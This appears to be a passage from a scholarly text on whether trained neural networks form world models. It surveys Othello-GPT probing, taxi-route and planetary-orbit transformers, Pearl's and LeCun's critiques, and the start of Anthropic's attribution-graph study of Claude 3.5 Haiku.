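The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) question how much simplicity explains in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. Newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, such as its small weights or short description, and in their view no theorem connects those properties to good generalisation. If they are right, these explanations rely on a substantial assumption that is easily mistaken for a familiar principle because both are called "simplicity".

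The bound Wilson uses is a theorem about individual solutions, so it partly answers this objection. But it holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours complicated solutions. It guarantees a low error only if training finds a solution that fits the data and had a high prior probability, and it doesn't explain why training should find one. Wilson argues that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, and that larger networks increase this advantage. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively with normally trained ones. He says it is an open question why larger networks favour compressible solutions.

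Wilson argues convincingly against the view that deep learning has refuted statistics. His argument gives less support to the claim that networks only match stored frequencies, because a short program for addition is also a good statistical solution. He also accepts that neural networks are unusually good at learning which inputs to treat as similar, which most older methods fix in advance, and he thinks predictions far from the data require this ability.

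The bounds also cover only the average error on cases drawn from the same source as the training data. A clock network and a pizza network that compress to the same size and make no training errors get the same guarantee. The bounds don't cover completions of "abaa", because that string never occurs.

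## Othello-GPT and the board position it recovers from lists of moves

The symbols in a modular addition table refer to nothing outside the table, so a network can learn everything about them from how they combine. Words are different because people use them to talk about things. This difference underlies the stochastic parrot argument that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning.

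Bender and Koller (2020) make this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

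The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about projects described in similar words. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "sticks" to anything, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. The octopus had only forms, so in their view it could never have learned this relation. They likewise argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without sample inputs and outputs, couldn't run a program because the code doesn't contain information about how to execute it.

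### Why lists of moves make a useful test

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board with eight rows (A to H) and eight columns (1 to 8). It starts with four discs on the central squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

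Suppose black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps the same disc on a diagonal and turns it white again. The disc has changed colour twice, but the transcript contains only "C5, C6". D5 never appears in any transcript, because it is occupied from the start and players can only play on empty squares.

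The colour of D5 still affects what black can do next:

| Disc on D5 | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| White (the actual position) | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| Black (if it had not turned white again) | B7, C7, E3, F3, F4 |

A learner that sees only game transcripts might predict legal moves from correlations between moves, or it might work out the board position. Finding out which it does is a way to test one part of the octopus argument, whether sequences of symbols are enough to recover a hidden situation that governs them. It doesn't test whether a learner can grasp anyone's intentions.

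The test is closest to the Java example, since working out a position from a list of moves is much like running a program. But the learner gets some help from the transcripts, because every move in them was legal and is therefore evidence about the position. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, where the Java code includes unit tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. They accept that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

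### Legal moves without memorised games

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting vector, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. They trained the network only to predict the next move, with no reward for winning.

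On games it hadn't trained on, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

There are far too many possible Othello games to memorise, but Li and his co-authors checked for memorisation anyway. Black has four possible opening moves, and they removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on 20 million of the remaining games had an error rate of only 0.02% on games that began with C5. It can't have been repeating stored sequences, since it had never seen a game with that opening. It may have seen some of the same positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

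### Reading and changing the board

To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal activity. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer of the network, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra, nonlinear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

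A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it might calculate the position from information about the moves instead of finding one that Othello-GPT had already calculated. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, whose activity also preserves some information about the moves. The probe therefore can't have calculated the position entirely by itself.

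Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the network. They adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If they changed D5 from white to black in the example above, the network should stop predicting D6 and start predicting B7 and F3.

They did this for 1,000 positions. If the altered board had five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the legal moves missing and the illegal ones included. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

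On these impossible boards, the network's predictions matched the legal moves. This result is the hardest to explain by stored frequencies, because no transcript can lead to such a position, so the training data has no record of which moves followed it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding by analogy with an Othello player who hears something outside call out legal moves. The player goes to look, finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board, and concludes that the caller was keeping track of the game. The intervention is like swapping one seed for the other sort and hearing the calls change to match the new layout.

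Bender and Koller could reply that recovering the board position is like learning syntax. They accept that a model might learn a kind of "deep syntax" from form alone, and the moves in Othello completely determine the position, much as the words of a sentence largely determine its grammatical structure. Messages about coconuts and bears don't determine the facts about them in this way. So the experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden state from sequences that depend on it, but leaves open whether text about the physical world determines enough about that world for a network to do the same.

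### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes failed because of the labels they used. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The best of these probes was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for the best linear probe using "black", "white" and "empty". Always guessing the most common state for each square at each point in the game gives about 62%.

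The change of labels matters because the players alternate. If the network represents a disc as "mine", the disc is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. To read off its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and the answer switches whenever either changes. This is the same XOR pattern as in the process with two random bits, which no weighted sum can compute. A nonlinear probe can, so the earlier probes had been translating the network's "mine" and "theirs" into black and white.

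When a probe fails, the network may still represent the information, but in terms the researcher didn't think of. Nanda and colleagues warn about projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so "mine" and "theirs" is a simpler way to label the pieces than black and white, even if black and white seem natural to somebody watching a game. Success with a simple probe is better evidence that the network represents the information than success with a complicated one, because a simple probe can calculate less by itself.

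A linear probe can pick out directions that a network doesn't use, as with the Mess3 network. So Nanda and his co-authors tested their probes by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, in the direction for "mine" or "theirs". The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the direction for "empty" made the network treat an occupied square as free, with an average of 0.02 errors.

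The linear code also let researchers trace some of the computation. The network almost immediately identifies which squares are empty, since a square is empty if its token hasn't appeared. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and changing this representation changes its predictions.

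### Many small rules

If the network first computed the board and then used it to find legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared before the complete board. This became more common as the game went on, and the network's representation of the board became less accurate.

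The network may use simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But it still uses the board position then, because changing a square after move 30 changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by a group led by a researcher who posts as jylin04, looked for the rules the network uses. One unit in the network's second layer follows roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs below it. But it checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, so it sometimes marks a disc as "theirs" when it is "mine", and later layers have to correct the error. The rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement in another column.

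Other units detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. In the earlier example, D6 is legal for black because D5 is "theirs" and D4 is "mine". Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and the group found 610 units that each detect one or more of them almost perfectly. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Similar units in the last layer lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the network has to spread its probability evenly over them.

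The group's best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board position with a large collection of local heuristics whose errors mostly cancel out, rather than with a single algorithm. They couldn't rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside the heuristics. A collection of heuristics looks very different from the compact method of the modular addition network.

Part of the difference comes from the design of transformers. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has eight layers and finishes working out the board after a move only in a late one, so the result isn't available to the early layers at the next move. One reader of the report pointed out that the network therefore has to rebuild the board each time from partly finished information, and that rules that are probably right are a sensible way to do this.

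Rofin and colleagues found evidence that this partly finished information matters. They trained a smaller Othello network while blocking pre-caching, so that training couldn't adjust the processing of earlier moves to help with later predictions. This network predicted moves worse, and probes recovered much less of the board from it.

### Other networks and chess

Other networks trained on Othello also learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models represented similar features of the board, and the researchers could match these features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the original experiments. It is stronger evidence that networks reliably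 learn to encode the board, but many different collections of heuristics could produce similar encodings.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that an earlier study found a linear code for the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and a stronger one in deeper networks. A single layer cannot carry out a long chain of updates, so very shallow computation can produce such a code.

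In 2021, before the Othello work, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess transcripts and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board, but the researchers didn't look inside it. Dubois (2026) writes in *From Tokens to States* that Adam Karvonen reproduced the Othello result in chess-playing models in 2024. Chess is a useful comparison because it has vastly more possible games than Othello. The 2024 report on heuristics suggests that Othello-GPT may be too large for its task, which would give it room to store rules that a network with less spare capacity would have to replace with something more general.

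### Is it a representation?

A thermometer's reading correlates with the number of people at the beach, but it doesn't represent that number. Philosophers therefore require more than correlation before calling something a representation. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many theories share, and add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Some theorists also require that a world model support planning.

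The first condition is that the internal state reliably carries information about the thing it represents. Othello-GPT meets this condition, since linear probes can recover the board almost perfectly from its internal state in games they weren't fitted on. The information also has the right causal history. The program that generated the training games could choose only moves the board allowed, so the board shaped the network through the training data.

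The system must also use this information, and the interventions show that Othello-GPT does, even on boards that no legal game could reach. Late in the game it seems to rely on other rules as well, but changing the represented board still changes its predictions.

The requirement that a representation can be wrong distinguishes it from a mere cause. Suppose a frog snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. If its brain state means whatever triggers it, the state means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To say that the frog made a mistake, we need a reason to think the state is supposed to detect flies. Many philosophers find this reason in how the state evolved or was learned. Training kept Othello-GPT's board code because it helped predict legal moves, which it does only if it matches the actual position. By that standard, a state that encodes D5 as "theirs" when it is "mine" is an error. The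 heuristic for A4 produces errors of this kind without any intervention, so Othello-GPT plausibly meets this requirement too.

Othello-GPT's illegal moves would provide a more direct test. When the network predicts one, researchers could check whether the probe shows a wrong disc that would have made the move legal, correct that disc, and see whether the network then predicts a legal move. The 2024 report lists studying these illegal moves as future work.

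There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plans, which would require using the board code to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Millière and Buckner point out that its predictions could instead come from a sophisticated learned response to the current position. Looking ahead doesn't help to predict a random move, so planning would not have improved the predictions of the network trained on random games. For the network trained on championship games, Li and colleagues found that predictions depended on many squares that didn't affect whether a move was legal. This is consistent with how experts choose moves, but a network could learn to imitate their choices without looking ahead.

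### World model or pattern matching?

People who disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model mostly accept the same experimental results. Millière and Buckner require only that a world model preserve the structure of its domain and guide behaviour, and they consider Othello-GPT a paradigm case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise describes it as having learned an internal model of the rules and the board. On this view, it doesn't matter that the network computes the board with heuristics, just as it doesn't matter whether a navigator calculates a ship's position with one formula or a book of tables.

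Another reader of the 2024 report argued that a collection of local rules may actually be an algorithm. A program for finding legal moves might consist of a few loops, but a computer running it performs a long series of small checks on particular squares. If a machine performed all the checks at once, an observer who had never seen the program could easily mistake them for unrelated rules.

The opposite answer uses a stricter definition, which also requires a world model to be coherent across its whole domain. Othello's rules are the same everywhere on the board, so a network that represented them that way wouldn't need separate rules for columns 4 and 5, or later layers to repair the errors of earlier ones. A short program never makes an illegal move, while Othello-GPT, with 25 million weights, does so in about one of every 10,000 predictions. On this view, Othello-GPT is just matching a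 very large number of patterns. Researchers have raised a similar objection to a model trained on taxi routes.

Even if the stricter definition is right, these patterns differ from the surface patterns that the claim about the mechanism describes, because the data contains only lists of moves and never the board. A unit that responds when D5 is "theirs" and D4 is "mine" is matching a pattern on the board, and it can do so after any order of moves that produces that pattern. Calling this pattern matching is accurate, but that doesn't imply that the network has learned only which moves tend to follow which.

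The reader who compared the heuristics to a running program also proposed deciding whether they amount to an algorithm by asking whether a short description could generate all of them. Such a description exists if most of the rules are copies of one rule for trapping discs, adapted to each square and direction, but not if they are full of exceptions and shortcuts that work only in particular parts of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses decision trees to describe what individual units respond to, and we would need a catalogue of such descriptions to find out which is the case.

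## Taxi routes and planetary orbits, predicted well without a correct model

Othello-GPT's local rules cover the 64-square board well enough that the network rarely predicts an illegal move. A city is bigger and less regular. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, although they had not learned a coherent street map. A later study found much the same with planetary orbits.

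### Directions through Manhattan

New York publishes the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides but not the streets in between, so the researchers computed the routes. Their map had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each route became a sequence of tokens: the starting junction, the destination, directions such as "east" and "north", and an end marker. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next token and did not give them the map.

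The first of three training sets contained the shortest route for each trip. The second contained shortest routes on copies of the map with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks through the streets.

On trips that weren't in its training set, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time, and its top prediction for the next turn was legal in nearly 100% of cases. A linear probe could identify the current junction from the network's internal activity 91% of the time. By the tests researchers had used on Othello-GPT, this network had learned the map.

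### Same place or different place?

The problem with checking single turns appears even on a tiny map. Suppose a town has one street, running west to east, with four junctions numbered 1 to 4.

| Junction | Legal next turns | Is "east, east" legal? | Is "west, west" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | yes | no |
| 2 | east, west | yes | no |
| 3 | east, west | no | yes |
| 4 | west | no | yes |

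Junctions 2 and 3 allow the same next turns, so a test of single turns can't show whether a model distinguishes them. On a street with 1,000 junctions, a program that always predicted "east" would give a legal turn at 999 of them without tracking its position. Vafa and colleagues make this point with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which a program that ignores the board still predicts a legal move more than 99% of the time.

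Longer sequences do separate the junctions, and the researchers based two measures on this. The first, compression, tests whether a model allows the same continuations after different routes to the same place. Starting from junction 1, "east" and "east, east, west" both lead to junction 2. If a model allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second, it treats junction 2 as two different places. The score is the share of such pairs of routes after which the model allows the same continuations. In the Manhattan test, both routes in a pair also had the same destination, and a continuation counted as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

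The other measure, distinction, tests whether the model gives different places different continuations. Its recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, so a model that allows "east, east" from both 2 and 3 has lower recall. Its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, so a model has lower precision if it allows "west" from 3 but not from 2, because that difference isn't real.

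| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network that found the shortest route 97% of the time treated two routes to the same junction as equivalent in only a tenth of cases. GPT-4 had a similar weakness on puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each. It therefore scored only 0.21 on compression.

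### Impossible streets and detours

To show what these scores mean, the researchers drew a map from each network's routes. They kept the real junctions and wrote an algorithm that added a false street only when no real one could account for a turn. Even the network trained on random walks, the best of the three, produced a map with some streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below.

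To test whether the network had the right map and had only made random mistakes, the researchers took correct routes and corrupted individual turns at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes, so the network's errors were not just random. However, the network's map was reconstructed from its output and doesn't directly show anything stored inside it.

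Detours made the network much less reliable. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The training routes average about 40 turns, so a 1% chance per turn would put at least one detour in roughly a third of them. The fall of 30 percentage points therefore suggests that a single detour nearly always made the route invalid.

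The network trained on random walks did far better. It still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random, and 74% of the time when three-quarters were. It was also much larger than the network trained on plain shortest routes, and it had 91 million training routes rather than 2.9 million. These differences can't fully explain the result, because the network trained on routes with altered lengths was just as large and had 31 million routes, yet it handled detours slightly worse than the shortest-route network.

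The content of the training routes seems to matter more. No shortest route includes a wrong turn, so a network trained only on such routes never has to predict what follows one. Its predictions after a wrong turn can't affect its training loss, just as completions of "abaa" couldn't in the experiment on strings of a's and b's. Random walks include every kind of turn. Similarly, the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both measures, while the copy trained on championship games did badly.

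### Predicting more than the next turn

Later studies changed what the network had to predict. In multi-token prediction, extra parts of the network predict tokens several steps ahead during training. Two routes that continue the same way then get similar internal vectors, which should help compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the shortest taxi routes. Predicting four tokens raised compression only from 0.108 to 0.119, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.298.

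A toy example in the same paper shows how precision is lost. The training data contain the paths A → C → E and B → D → E. Learning to predict E two steps ahead makes the network represent C and D more similarly, because both lead to E. This also makes it more likely to predict a move from A to D, which never occurred. When the researchers also trained the network's forecasts to match its own later internal vectors, its compression score reached 0.143, and the share of valid routes with a 1% chance of detours rose from 69% to 73%. These gains are small, and the network still fails on compression six times out of seven.

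In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the random walks instead. Their method adds a small network that takes the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the final vector at the next position. They prove that if both this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, each vector must be a belief state, a complete summary of the kind a recurrent network has to carry forward. This is because one could read the next token's probabilities from the vector, update the vector with that token, and repeat this to the end of the sequence without looking back at earlier tokens.

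| Training on random walks | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal vector | 0.71 | 95% |

The baseline already scores well above the original study's 0.50 and 74%. Teoh and colleagues made six passes through the data instead of one because they found that performance hadn't settled after a single pass, so part of the original failure was unfinished training. Multi-token prediction handled detours as well as next-latent prediction did, but without any gain in compression, so the detour and compression tests don't measure quite the same thing. The map drawn from the best network still had errors, though they were scattered and mostly local.

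In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (September 2026) found a much larger effect from changing the objective. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a rule. In one, "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained networks on two-step paths and withheld 5% of the moves, all of which could be deduced from the rule and the remaining moves.

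Networks that were given the state after each step learned every move in the training set but did no better than chance on the withheld moves, even when they were larger or trained for longer. Accuracy on the withheld moves averaged 96% when the networks were given only the starting state and the actions, and had to work out the states in between. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space networks, and for three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, or one action has the same effect as two others in a row.

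The same trick partly worked on language models. The researchers trained them on family relationships between people with invented names, written either as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". On withheld facts about grandparents, the first wording gave about 1% accuracy and the second 73%. Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent when parents could have several children.

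No version learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. Accuracy also fell when an inference depended on another withheld move. With two-step training, it was 95% for moves that followed directly from the training data, 49% for those that needed one more inference and 15% for those that needed two more. Four-step training raised accuracy on moves that needed one more inference to 95%. Since the paths were identical under both objectives, Detkov and Thomson show that a network can miss a rule its data support under one objective and learn it under another that requires combining steps.

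### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa regards the two models as equally good at predicting planetary orbits. But Newton's ideas also worked on new problems, such as predicting the path of a cannonball.

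*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of knowledge a transformer acquires. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

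The researchers fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task. Many rules fit a hundred examples, so the network's outputs on other cases reveal which kinds of rules it tends to learn, called its inductive bias. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the correct output depended on a planet's Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative position and relative velocity. A network that relied on this state should give similar outputs for planets in similar states. This one often didn't, and it often gave similar outputs for planets in different states.

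They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. In our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. Here are three of the results, where r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the masses:

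| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

In the formula for sample 2, gravity does not depend on distance. A simple method, given the true states, did recover Newton's law on all five samples by looking up the two most similar examples.

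The strange formulas show that the network's predictions don't obey Newton's law, or any single law across the samples. They shouldn't be taken as rules the network follows, because a search for short formulas returns something odd whenever the numbers it has to fit are wrong. The comparison was uneven because the simple method received each planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from the planet's path. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from every test system in the training data. The network also failed the test on our own solar system, which avoids this problem because they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1.

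They also gave three commercial models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor, although all three models could presumably have stated Newton's law. This was a small test on five solar systems with models from 2025. Vafa told MIT that the study tested only whether such systems had progressed from prediction to a world model so far, not whether they could.

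### Recovering the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins began as an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It needed accurate distances to compute a force that depends on them, but the best linear reading of the bins' positions from the trained network had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

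They made three changes. They gave coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers, added noise to its inputs during training so that it learned to recover from small errors, and limited it to the last two positions instead of the last 100.

| Positions in view | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the network saw a long stretch of the orbit, its activity encoded the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account, but when it saw only a short stretch, its activity encoded the gravitational force. The longer stretch also gave better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than working from the last two points. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's solution here.

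The short view comes close to dictating the answer. For a small time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions almost has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Limiting it to two positions already uses the fact that Newton's equation needs no more. The simulation was also easier because the sun had the same mass in every system. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. Their result shows that a transformer can represent the force, and that whether it does depends on choices about the input that the loss doesn't determine. An earlier network mentioned by Vafa and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation itself, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

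### Pearl's charge of curve fitting

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, said in a 2018 interview with *Quanta Magazine* that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting". He argues that we can learn from observational data how often things occur together, but generally not what would happen if somebody intervened.

Suppose half of a group of patients choose to take a drug, and 80% of those who take it recover, compared with 50% of those who don't. If the drug causes the difference, giving it to everyone would raise the overall recovery rate from 65% to 80%. If the drug does nothing and healthier patients are more likely to choose it, the rate would stay at 65%. Both explanations assign the same probability to every record, so they have the same cross-entropy loss. More records of the same kind won't show which is correct,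 but an experiment that assigned the drug at random would.

Pearl also worked out conditions under which observations do determine the effect of an intervention, for example when the records include how healthy the patients were and nothing else influenced their choice of treatment. These conditions are assumptions about causes, and they have to be based on something other than the frequencies.

The taxi results fit this argument fairly well. A detour is an intervention that overrides the network's choice. Shortest routes record only what an ideal driver would do, while random walks resemble a randomised experiment, and the network trained on random walks handled detours best. But the taxi data have no hidden cause like the patients' health. The network failed because its training data lacked certain cases, which more varied observation can fix.

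Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested a stronger reading of Pearl's charge in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). A passive learner doesn't choose the actions in its data, but the data can still record interventions by others. Internet text contains many such records, including reports of drug trials and programmers' explanations of how they found a bug. The researchers trained networks to imitate an expert that experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the networks could act for themselves, they also experimented, and they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in training. Language models could also pick up such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations. So a system trained only to predict can learn how to find causes. This doesn't contradict Pearl,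 because the training data contained interventions and the networks carried out new ones when tested.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied agents that make decisions in an environment where someone may intervene to change the causes at work. They proved that if an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough range of these interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the decisions alone. For a perfect agent, the reconstruction is exact. Any agent that handles interventions this well must therefore have the causal knowledge that Pearl says observation generally can't supply.

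Richens and three co-authors proved a related theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), about agents that can reach many different goals over many steps. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor succeeds in stepping forward 70% of the time, and it can aim for either at most k successes or more than k in its next 100 attempts. A perfect agent would choose "more than k" when k is 69 and "at most k" when k is 70, so the point where its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. One can estimate all the probabilities that govern the environment by repeating this for every action in every situation. The estimates become more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and its goals take more steps. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result, and it assumes the agent can fully observe its environment.

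Neither theorem conflicts with the taxi study. The network trained on shortest routes was excellent at one kind of goal when undisturbed, but it failed after a single detour, so it isn't the kind of agent the theorems cover. The theorems hold however an agent stores its model, whether as a compact map or as thousands of separate rules, provided its decisions are good enough.

### LeCun's objection to predicting tokens

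Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a 2022 position paper that the problem is what models are trained to predict. In Dubois's summary, LeCun holds that predicting tokens can't produce the structured representations that planning requires. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an internal encoding of the next observation, given an action. A robot using JEPA could compare the predicted results of several actions before carrying one out.

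Dubois answers that this confuses a model's inputs and outputs with what it represents internally. Othello-GPT takes in and produces only moves, but its internal activity encodes the board. He also argues that a language model is already a restricted world model, whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. On this view, multi-token and next-latent prediction are intermediate steps toward JEPA.

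The point about the interface is a good answer to the claim that token prediction can't produce representations of a state at all. The formal argument shows less, because under that definition even a bigram table would count as a world model. The answer also leaves out that a network can represent the state and still fail. A probe could read the current junction from the taxi network trained on shortest routes 91% of the time, but that network still couldn't recover from a wrong turn.

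Next-latent prediction can use ordinary text, since the network's own vectors supply the extra targets. JEPA needs recordings of what was observed, what was done and what happened next. Pearl's argument also implies a need for this kind of data. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with some ten trillion tokens of text.

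## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and plans rhymes

The networks trained on taxi routes and orbits each did one job, and the researchers knew what a correct model of the city or the solar system would contain. Nobody has a comparable reference for a commercial language model, which has learned thousands of tasks from ordinary text. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024, arrives at particular answers.

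### Tracing a computation

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wanted a tool that could reveal steps nobody had guessed. Looking at the model's units directly isn't much help, because a typical unit responds to several unrelated things.

They therefore trained a substitute for the part of each layer that works on one position at a time. The substitute consists of 30 million artificial units called features. Training makes the features reproduce what the original units did while keeping nearly all of them switched off at any moment, because rarely active features tend to be easier to interpret. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages in which it is active and looks for what they have in common, such as a mention of Texas law.

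For each prompt, the researchers copied the original model's attention into the substitute and added corrections wherever the two still differed. They could then calculate how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others and the final answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call the result an attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The team removed weak links from each graph and grouped related features by hand.

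One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested it by changing activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas, so both a two-step inference and a stored association contributed to the answer.

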